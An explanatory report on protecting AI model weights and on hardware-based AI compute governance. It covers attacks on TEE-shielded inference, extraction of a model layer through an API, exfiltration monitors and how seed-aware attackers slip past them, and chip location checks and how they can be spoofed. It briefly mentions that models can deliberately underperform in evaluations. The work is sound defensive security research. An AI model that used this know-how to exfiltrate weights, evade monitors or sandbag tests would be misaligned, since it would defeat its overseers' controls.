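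### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

Partial shielding divides a model between a TEE on the main processor and a GPU that the host can read. The TEE keeps the secrets and does the lighter steps. The GPU does the large matrix multiplications, which take most of the time, using disguised weights. For example, a developer might shuffle the columns of a weight matrix and give only the TEE the correct order. The GPU's results come back shuffled, and the TEE rearranges them.

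Partial shielding could let a secret model run quickly on phones, cars and older servers. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains that a TEE on a main processor computes too slowly for large models and may also have too little memory. An older SGX enclave may have only 128 megabytes, and Arm's TrustZone, a TEE common in phones, has 16 to 64. A GPU with a confidential mode would solve both problems, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that few chips besides NVIDIA's recent server GPUs have mature support for such a mode.

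The TEE must also be able to undo the disguise with little computation. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, adding a fresh random number to every weight would hide the weights well. But undoing it would take the TEE as much work as the multiplication it passed to the GPU. Designers therefore shuffle or rescale the weights, or add noise with a simple structure that the TEE can remove quickly, though an attacker can look for that structure too.

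### How reused noise exposed the weights

Saini and colleagues studied a design called TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights. Its TEE also adds random noise to some of the model's intermediate results before sending them to the GPU, so that an observer cannot work out the shuffle. To remove the noise afterwards, the TEE needs the result of applying the GPU's multiplication to the noise alone. For fresh noise, the TEE has to do that multiplication itself.

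A shortcut avoids this work. When the system starts, the TEE creates a few noise patterns, n₁ to n_K, and calculates the effect of the weights W on each one. For every query it then mixes the patterns in new random proportions, α₁ to α_K, and mixes their effects in the same proportions:

noise = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

effect of the noise = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

The researchers measured the difference on LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model, with ten patterns:

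| | Fresh noise for every query | Ten stored patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 187 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Output with eight requests at once | 0.5 tokens per second | 18.6 tokens per second |
| TEE memory needed per layer | About 224 megabytes | About 0.7 megabytes |

Every query mixes the same patterns in different proportions, so the noise can vary in only ten independent ways, while the data it hides has more than 14,000 dimensions. An attacker who controls the host can collect enough samples to learn what the noise has in common across queries and filter it out. That reveals the secret shuffle, and then the weights. Saini and colleagues treat this as a new case of reusing secret material, which cryptographers have long known is dangerous.

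In tests on four open models, the attack recovered the shuffle for a single layer in about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B, 14 for Gemma 3 27B, 25 for LLaMA-3 70B and 101 for LLaMA-3.1 405B. LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers, so at that rate the whole model would take a little over three hours. The recovered copy scored the same as the original on a maths test. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

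The speed tests ran on real SGX hardware, but the attacks ran against simulations of the protocols. The attack on the weights assumes that the host can choose the TEE's inputs. Blocking strange queries might slow an attacker down but would not fix the underlying flaw.

Using more patterns, or a random selection of them each time, only delayed the attack. Saini and colleagues advise designers never to reuse secret material between queries and to make sure an attacker learns nothing by comparing queries. A trusted server could supply noise for the device to use once, but the device would then need a network connection, and many developers run models locally to avoid needing one. Generating fresh noise quickly on the device remains an unsolved problem.

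The same shortcut also undermined a check for false results from the GPU. Two systems, Soter and TSQP, add test inputs whose answers are known to the GPU's work. Because they build these tests from a fixed set, an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

### Repairs that did not hold

Other disguises have also failed. Liu and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues broke five of them in 2025 and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column of weights. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak too. The secret vector is hard to see in any one column, but it stands out when an attacker examines all the columns together. Without querying the originals, Liu and colleagues made copies of three text and image classifiers that gave the same answers as the originals on 94–99.5%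 of test inputs.

ArrowCloak's designers gave a mathematical argument that recovering the weights would require solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is very hard. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. The designers had rewritten their scheme to look like Learning with Errors, but had not shown that someone who broke the scheme could also solve that problem.

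A month later, Zhou and colleagues described a weakness shared by ArrowCloak, TSQP and a third scheme, LoRO. Some systems change the disguise regularly so that an attacker cannot study one version for long. Zhou and colleagues' attack exploits these changes by combining several versions to recover more of the model. They also proposed a stronger disguise, which on average left the attacker no better off than someone who could only query the model. But they tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and they do not claim that it is secure in general, which seems prudent given what happened to ArrowCloak.

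Both 2026 attacks on ArrowCloak assume that the owner made the secret model by further training a public one, so a developer that trained its model from scratch would be less exposed to them. The attack on reused noise needs no public model.

Full shielding, with a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode, exposes much less to an attacker because the host can access the weights only as ciphertext. With partial shielding, an attacker can record the disguised weights and wait for someone to publish a better attack.

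Partial shielding may not be faster than using a confidential GPU. In the LLaMA-3 8B test, it reduced the model's speed by more than 90%, while Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of only 1–3% with well-configured software on a confidential GPU. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and hardware, but partial shielding looks like a poor choice for valuable weights wherever confidential GPUs are available.

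### What a model's answers reveal

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered an entire layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the paid interface that customers used. Their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), puts the cost at under $20.

The attack targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

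scores = W × internal state

The internal state is a list of h numbers, and the vocabulary is much larger than h, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways, whatever the prompts are. An attacker can count those ways to learn h, the model's width. With enough lists, the attacker can also recover the weights W, apart from an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes its columns. OpenAI's interface did not return the full scores, but customers could reconstruct them by adjusting the scores of chosen tokens and looking at the probabilities of the most likely ones.

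Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also measured the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 and estimated that extracting the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI had given permission, confirmed the widths, and asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths.

This was the first precise information anyone had taken from a deployed model of this type, but it covered only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer holds about 2% of the weights. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. A competitor can also copy a model's behaviour without obtaining its weights, by training a new model to imitate its answers. The researchers left open whether stealing a layer adds much to that threat.

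OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested changes that included adding noise to the scores and removing the option to adjust them. A milder change is to refuse requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack cost about ten times as much.

A TEE would not have prevented this, because the program inside would have sent out only the numbers the interface was designed to return. A loader can meet the requirement not to copy out the weights and still reveal some of them through its outputs, so the owner also has to decide how much detail each answer should contain.

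### Limiting how much data can leave

Weights are much larger than most stolen data, so a defender can make them harder to steal by capping the traffic that leaves the servers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing data. Unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. The controls were among more than 100 security measures aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

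A cap on outgoing data limits theft regardless of how the attacker got in. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no one can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights compress much further than defenders had assumed, so a cap based on a model's full size would be too high.

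The cap must also leave room for customers' answers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest compressing the answers so the owner can set a lower cap. They used a language model tuned to the topic to shrink chat text to about a tenth of its size without changing a word.

They also tested a far stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model sends out only yes or no. A smaller model outside the protected area drafts an answer, asks ten questions about it, and uses the replies to revise the draft, so only ten bits leave the protected area. On problems that the large model could solve and the small one could not, this fixed 23–72% of the wrong answers on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones.

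Those figures overstate how well the method works, because in the main tests the large model could see the correct answer when it replied. The small model also improved when it answered its own questions. On school maths problems, it fixed 19% of its errors alone and 23% with the large model's help, and on some other tests it did just as well alone. The tests covered maths, science and code, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about essays or advice. For now, ordinary compression seems the more practical way to lower a cap.

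### Recomputing answers to detect theft

A bandwidth cap has to let answers through, so an attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. To detect this, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the provider log each prompt and answer, along with the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server then recomputes a random sample of the answers and looks for tokens that differ.

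The match is not perfect even on an honest server, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the researchers' experiments, rounding left the choice open for about 2% of tokens. The checker has to tolerate these differences, which gives an attacker some room to hide data. If it would accept |Aₜ| different tokens at position t, the amount hidden in an answer is limited by:

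hidden bits ≤ the sum of log₂|Aₜ| over all positions

A token position can carry no hidden data if only one token is acceptable there, and at most one bit if two are. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity would remain on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

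The paper reports a false alarm rate below 1% in its summary but 0.01% in its list of results. The difference matters because a busy service could not investigate one false alarm in every hundred checks.

Checking answers takes less computing time than generating them. The trusted server checks only a sample, and it can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token, which typically gives 3–10 times the throughput. Cryptographic proofs that an answer is correct would require less trust, but producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of LLaMA-2.

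The 2025 paper left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, keep a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by:

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ, which is set using earlier answers, controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor averages seven scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee depends on the prompts, model and software staying as they were during calibration, so a software update may require a new calibration.

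In simulations on four open models, the monitor detected every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged an honest server. An alarm based on the 2025 method missed all of these attackers and flagged every honest server. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2025 method, because the earlier paper did not specify when to trigger the alarm, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to choose a rule. They triggered it at the first token rated dangerous.

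Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. The monitor detected all of them on Qwen3-32B when they hid about 0.026 bits per token, but it detected none on Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token.

At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens. A service producing 75 billion tokens a day, the most that OpenRouter had been sending Phala, would need almost ten years, though compressing the weights first would shorten this. Leaking a 32-byte key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. These figures are calculated from the published rate, not measured in tests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also warn that slow leaks could still carry small secrets.

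### Where these checks fall short

Recomputing answers works only if the attacker cannot get data out another way. Rinberg and colleagues assume that all data leaves through one logged interface and that nobody has tampered with the logs or the checking server. NEAR AI's intruder, however, moved from the inference server into the company's other systems. The method also cannot detect attacks that extract information from the model's normal answers, such as the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models, because an honest recomputation would produce the same answers.

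It would probably also miss a padding leak, since it compares the tokens in an answer and ignores any stray bytes sent with them. A trusted gateway that rebuilt each message from its text alone would remove those bytes. Both points are inferences that neither paper tests.

Logging every prompt also conflicts with a promise that the provider cannot read prompts. The provider could run the checking server in a second TEE, but that server needs the weights too, so the owner would have another copy to protect.

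Both defences are harder to use when a model runs in a customer's building, because a customer that controls the network there can remove a bandwidth cap or bypass the log. The model's owner would have to run the network equipment itself or rely on an operator it trusts, as Anthropic can with AWS.

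## Attested checks for governing AI compute

Some researchers and politicians want to use attestation to check how people use AI chips and models. In an attested governance check, a TEE signs the result so that a regulator or treaty partner can rely on it without controlling the machine. Unlike key release, where a model's owner uses attestation to protect a secret on someone else's machine, a governance check lets an outsider learn something that the machine's owner may prefer to hide. The program doing the check may send out more than its result, as in a padding leak, or the host may give it false information and get a wrong answer signed.

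Most current rules on AI compute depend on companies' own figures. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check how much computing a developer had used.

Export controls have a similar gap. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million NVIDIA H100s there by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

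### What the checks would establish

Proposals cover five main questions, and they are at very different stages:

| Question | How hardware could help answer it | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | A server at a known place times the chip's signed reply | A demonstration on H100s, and optional tracking software from NVIDIA |
| How much computing has it done? | A protected counter records its operations | Designs, and ordinary counters meant for debugging |
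| Which model is running? | A TEE hashes the weights before using them | A prototype with a small model |
| Did the model take an agreed evaluation? | A TEE runs the test and signs the score | The same prototype |
| Does the operator have a valid licence? | The chip checks a signed permit and stops without one | Designs |

In an early proposal from 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could later compare those copies with the developer's record of the training run. A 2024 report on governable chips from CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

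A RAND study of existing chips from the same year noted that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, and that a licence could set limits on them. Ansari, who summarises both reports, considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because firmware can access the counters and their designers did not expect tampering.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more ambitious design. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor could count operations, enforce a licence or confirm which kind of model the chip was training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025)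 considers both building these parts into new chips and retrofitting them to existing ones.

Supporters see this as a basis for international agreements, because one device could enforce whatever rules the parties chose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours the idea but describes the modules as conceptual. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published figures on how much a chip would slow down if all its data passed through one.

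Petrie has also proposed spreading the protection over a chip in thousands of small blocks. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each block would generate a random number and request a licence signed by the licensing authority. The block would check the signature with a public key built permanently into the chip, then count down an allowance as the chip worked. The random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single enclosure would protect them all.

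Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. By the CNAS estimate, a programme started today would take five and a half to eight years to reach enough chips. Governments may not have that long. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, which would leave more producers outside any agreement.

AICert, a tool meant to produce a verifiable record of how a model was trained, was also unfinished. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned against using it in real systems as of August 2025.

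### From an agreed test to a signed score

The most complete example is an evaluation that runs inside a TEE. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed it for a developer who will not hand over the weights and an auditor who will not hand over the questions, since a developer who had them could train the model to pass. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
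2. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of keys, and issues an attestation that includes the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions.
4. The TEE decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the model and the test program from interfering with the TEE's other software.
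5. The test program returns one overall score.
6. The TEE obtains a signed attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

A developer could still pass the test with one model and give customers another. To prevent this, the TEE that serves customers hashes the model it receives and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. It can also sign each answer together with the score, so a customer who receives a harmful answer can prove which model produced it.

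Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which has no GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they had compressed to fit. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU:

| | Compressed model in the TEE | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.84 tokens per second | 202 tokens per second |
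| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The TEE itself does not seem to have affected the scores, because the compressed model got 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in two runs without it. Schnabl and colleagues say that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches their run without the TEE on an ordinary processor. With the TEE, the ratio is about 48 at their prices. They expect that a version on confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements on NVIDIA's B200 suggest that it could be much lower.

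Compression creates a more lasting problem, because the auditor tests a slightly different model from the one that customers use. The design allows a TEE to compress the model and sign a statement that one version came from the other. This doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike, and in this case their MMLU scores differed by more than seven percentage points.

A correctly computed score can also mislead. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model did this on a test of dangerous abilities, the TEE would correctly attest to a score that understated those abilities.

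### What a report can give away

The evaluation keeps the weights inside the TEE, but the report has to leave. An illustrative report could consist of six fields and nothing else:

| Field | Size | Permitted contents |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1 byte | The number 1 |
| Verdict | 1 byte | 0 for fail, 1 for pass |
| Questions passed | 2 bytes | A whole number from 0 to 500 |
| Challenge | 32 bytes | The value that the regulator sent for this test |
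| Model | 32 bytes | A hash computed inside the TEE |
| Test program and questions | 32 bytes | A hash computed inside the TEE |

The report is exactly 100 bytes long, and the regulator can predict most of those bytes. The challenge must match the one the regulator sent, the hashes must match the agreed files, and the verdict must follow from the number of questions passed. Only that number can vary freely, and since it has 501 possible values, it carries about nine bits of information.

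This limit matters because the auditor's test program has access to the model, and a dishonest auditor could try to hide part of the weights in the score. At nine bits per test, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost 900 billion tests. A 32-byte key would take only 29, so the TEE should keep keys away from the test program, and the developer should limit how often the test can run. A score stored as an eight-byte decimal number could hide several times as much data per test in its last digits, and a free-text comment could hide far more.

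The choice of number format could also bring back the padding problem. If the programmer stored the number of questions passed in eight bytes and sent the report as an ordinary C structure, the compiler would insert six padding bytes before that number. Sending the report as a plain block of bytes, the method SEI prefers, avoids this.

Even a perfectly packed report reveals more than the verdict. A model's hash changes when the model does, so anyone reading a public log can see when a developer has a new version, though they can't reconstruct the model from the hash. A rival or a thief could learn from a high score on a test of dangerous abilities which model is worth stealing. The time between the challenge and the report also hints at the model's size. A developer may therefore reasonably ask for some reports to go only to the regulator, although Schnabl and colleagues' design publishes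 them all.

A small, fully specified report is much easier to verify than a general interface because reviewers can list every permitted value and the receiving program can reject everything else. A tool like Edger8r lacks this advantage because its users define their own structures, as Van Bulck and colleagues pointed out about padding.

The code that writes the report could be short too. A tool such as Pandora runs out of time or memory on large programs, but it might be able to follow every path through a program that only fills in six fields. This works only if that program is separate from the software that runs the model, which may contain millions of lines, and receives nothing from the test except the number of questions passed. No published study has built and tested such a program, so these advantages are inferences.

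### How a location check works

A strict format does not ensure that the contents are true. In a location check, for example, the chip can determine where it is only from signals that the owner's network carries.

GPS is a poor solution because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main alternative, which times a message. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

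greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the responding device is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the device is nearby, while a slow one may mean only that the network was busy.

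Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could use private fibre lines to make a chip appear closer. This is compatible with the previous account. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, so a private line can be faster than a regulator expects, though still slower than the physical limit. A regulator who calculates with the physical limit avoids this trick, but each reply then leaves a larger area where the chip could be, so the regulator needs more landmarks near the places where chips tend to disappear. Avellar and Grunewald also note that an attacker could take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

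The method looks cheap for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. The higher figure covers 500 servers at $25,000 each, according to Transformer. An early demonstration on H100s worked using servers rented from Google.

NVIDIA has built something similar but weaker, which it describes as optional software that helps data centre operators monitor the performance, temperature and power use of their GPUs. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software estimates a chip's location by contacting NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as other internet services, and that Blackwell chips would get it first. The software could help an honest company notice missing chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

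A check based on timed replies also misses chips that are switched off, and Transformer reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit. Regulators would notice the diversion only later, when chips that should have come online in, say, Malaysia did not respond. They would need a register of every exported chip to know which ones were missing.

### Identifying the chip that replies

The signature on a reply identifies the key that signed it, but the regulator has to assume that the key is still in the chip. An owner who extracted the key could move the chip to another country and leave a cheap computer near the landmark to answer challenges. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead.

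Tee and Happel's program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. Each test starts from a new number that changes the race, so the owner cannot replay an old result. In trials on 24 rented NVIDIA H200s, the program matched a single result to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time.

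These are good results for identifying a chip, but the method is far too slow to measure distance. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal travels 1,000 kilometres and back in only 10 milliseconds. An owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise that a faster or less regular run would give an owner room to cheat, but they do not report how much the running time varied. They also have not yet tested whether a fingerprint survives transport, heat and years of use.

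For now, it may be better to use a fingerprint as a separate check on the chip's identity and to measure timing with the signed reply, which is much faster. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also combines a physical fingerprint with network delays, for rented GPUs that offer no attestation. It is meant for cooperative hosts, so it doesn't cover the smugglers that export controls target.

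### Honest programs with incomplete information

Other checks depend on the owner in less obvious ways. Even if every registered chip counts its operations correctly, a developer can split a training run across many chips and leave some of them unregistered. A regulator who added up the reports would then underestimate the compute used to train the model.

Licences need a clock that the owner cannot set back, like the one behind Meta's expiring approvals. They also need stored data that the owner cannot replace with an old copy, because doing so would restore an allowance that the chip had already used up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions guarantees of "state continuity", which would prevent this, but adds that full governance functions are not yet available on most chips.

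An attestation can show that a machine ran a particular program, but not that another machine didn't run a forbidden one. All these checks share this limit, and better code cannot remove it. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once focused its inspections on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency now considers a much wider range of information about each country. AI regulators would likewise need evidence from outside the registered machines, such as shipping records and the electricity use of large buildings.

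### When the owner has years with the machine

Governance checks have to work on machines whose owners may want to cheat and will have the hardware for its whole working life. An owner can buy spare chips and ruin several while learning to open them. The owner doesn't have to hide from guards or colleagues, and controls the power, the network and the installation of updates. Attack methods will also improve over the years, while the chip stays the same.

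Tee and Happel suggest that a chip's owner might extract its keys with a laser scanning microscope or a focused ion beam, which can cut into the chip's circuits. Both are specialist laboratory instruments, but the memory attacks of 2025 needed only cheap equipment.

A single stolen key undermines some checks more than others. If every chip has its own key and its own entry in a register, a smuggler has to extract the key from each chip they move. Transformer reports that some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs, so having to repeat a slow laboratory attack on each chip would be a serious obstacle. A dishonest developer needs only one key to forge an evaluation score, because one machine can sign the results for a model that runs on thousands. Regulators should therefore trust a signed evaluation from the developer's own building less than a signed location. This is an inference from how the checks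 work, since no published study compares them.

A successful attack can also go unnoticed for longer than the theft of a model. Stolen weights may turn up in a competitor's product, but a false report looks just like a true one, so the owner can keep sending false reports for years.

### Seals, inspections and several checks at once

Supporters of hardware governance mostly accept that a determined state could break a chip's protection. Ansari argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident rather than perfectly tamper-resistant, so that if the owner did break in, the attack would leave marks that an inspector would find. IAEA inspectors already rely on tamper-evident equipment to monitor nuclear material.

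This is a more realistic aim, but seals work only if someone examines them. An enclosure could help by erasing the chip's key when opened, much as Hess and colleagues suggested for WhatsApp's servers. The chip would then stop responding, and the regulator would notice remotely. But ordinary breakdowns would look the same. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 100,000 GPUs would have to explain about 450 unresponsive chips a year.

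Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group shipped the real servers, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers.

This case is a good reason to combine methods, because a replica that cannot switch on cannot sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors first check serial numbers and then request an attestation from a working chip. Inspection also makes up for a weakness of attestation, since an inspector can see whether the chip is in the rack or a small computer is responding in its place.

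Inspectors cannot visit every site, so Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which is too little time to bring it back from another country unnoticed. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less favourable to mailing chips. It ranks timed replies above mailed chips and video inspections, and recommends timed replies backed by physical inspections. CSET concludes that such a system would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs at an affordable price, but says the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. That seems fairer than calling the technology either proven or infeasible.

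Data that cloud companies already collect can provide another check. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests did not include operators trying to disguise their work, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the software would detect training by a dishonest owner. Disguising the power use while also forging the attestations would still be harder than doing either alone.

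Using several brands of TEE can make a model's weights easier to steal. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on hardware from different vendors, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. An attacker would then have to break every brand to falsify every result. But each TEE would also hold a copy of the weights, so breaking the weakest one would be enough to steal the model. For a valuable secret model, it may be safer to run the test on one well-guarded machine and check its result by other means.

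### The Chip Security Act

The US may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, compared with 180 days in the 2025 bill.

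The Act might not lead to attested checks, because periodic on-site audits also count as a security mechanism and the Commerce Department would choose which methods to accept. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The alleged deception of inspectors in the Super Micro case makes this objection persuasive.

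By July, lawmakers were trying to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed and that the full defence bill could appear within days. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

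The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the outcome, but the H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's software support the claim that basic tracking is possible, though they don't show that it would withstand a smuggler's attempts to defeat it.

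### Surveillance, backdoors and trust in the vendor

Foreign customers may worry about surveillance. Transformer notes that timed replies give only a rough distance and reveal none of the data on the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, adds that companies would show where their chips are rather than be tracked by the government, and that sites without an internet connection could use audits. These are reasonable answers for a system that only times replies. But a broader monitoring service, such as NVIDIA's, also collects data on how hard the chips are working, which could reveal more about a customer's business than the country where the customer operates.

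NVIDIA says that its chips contain no backdoors or "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely, and argues that both would be dangerous. The group replies in *The Chip Security Act*, a page answering critics, that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. But the sentence it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, a mechanism that limits where a chip works. That sentence leaves manufacturers free to refuse such features but doesn't ban them.

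The fear of remote control has some basis in the proposals. In its 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggested that regulators might lock or slow down chips in forbidden places once the hardware allowed it. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which operators of advanced GPUs would need a licence and chips would have to pass a check before connecting. A mechanism that stops unlicensed chips would also let whoever controls the licences stop a licensed operator's chips by refusing to renew the licence.

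China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned NVIDIA over its verification functions, according to *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* in Tom's Hardware. Transformer reports a concern that such features could push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though Huawei's chips remain well behind. If many buyers switched, American checks would cover a smaller share of the world's AI computing.

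Anyone who relies on these checks must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which installs the signing keys and often judges the evidence too. For example, Intel says its attestation service checks evidence about the main processor itself but sends evidence about an NVIDIA GPU to NVIDIA's service. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would keep a chip seller from judging its own customers, but the third party would still rely on keys that the seller installed.

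The problem would be worse under a treaty, because a country that regards the US as a rival has little reason to trust a signature from an American chip. The guarantee-processor proposal recommends open-source designs for the part that holds the keys, so that each country's engineers could inspect them. The engineers would still have to confirm that the factory had built the chip to the published design, which a signature from the chip cannot prove.
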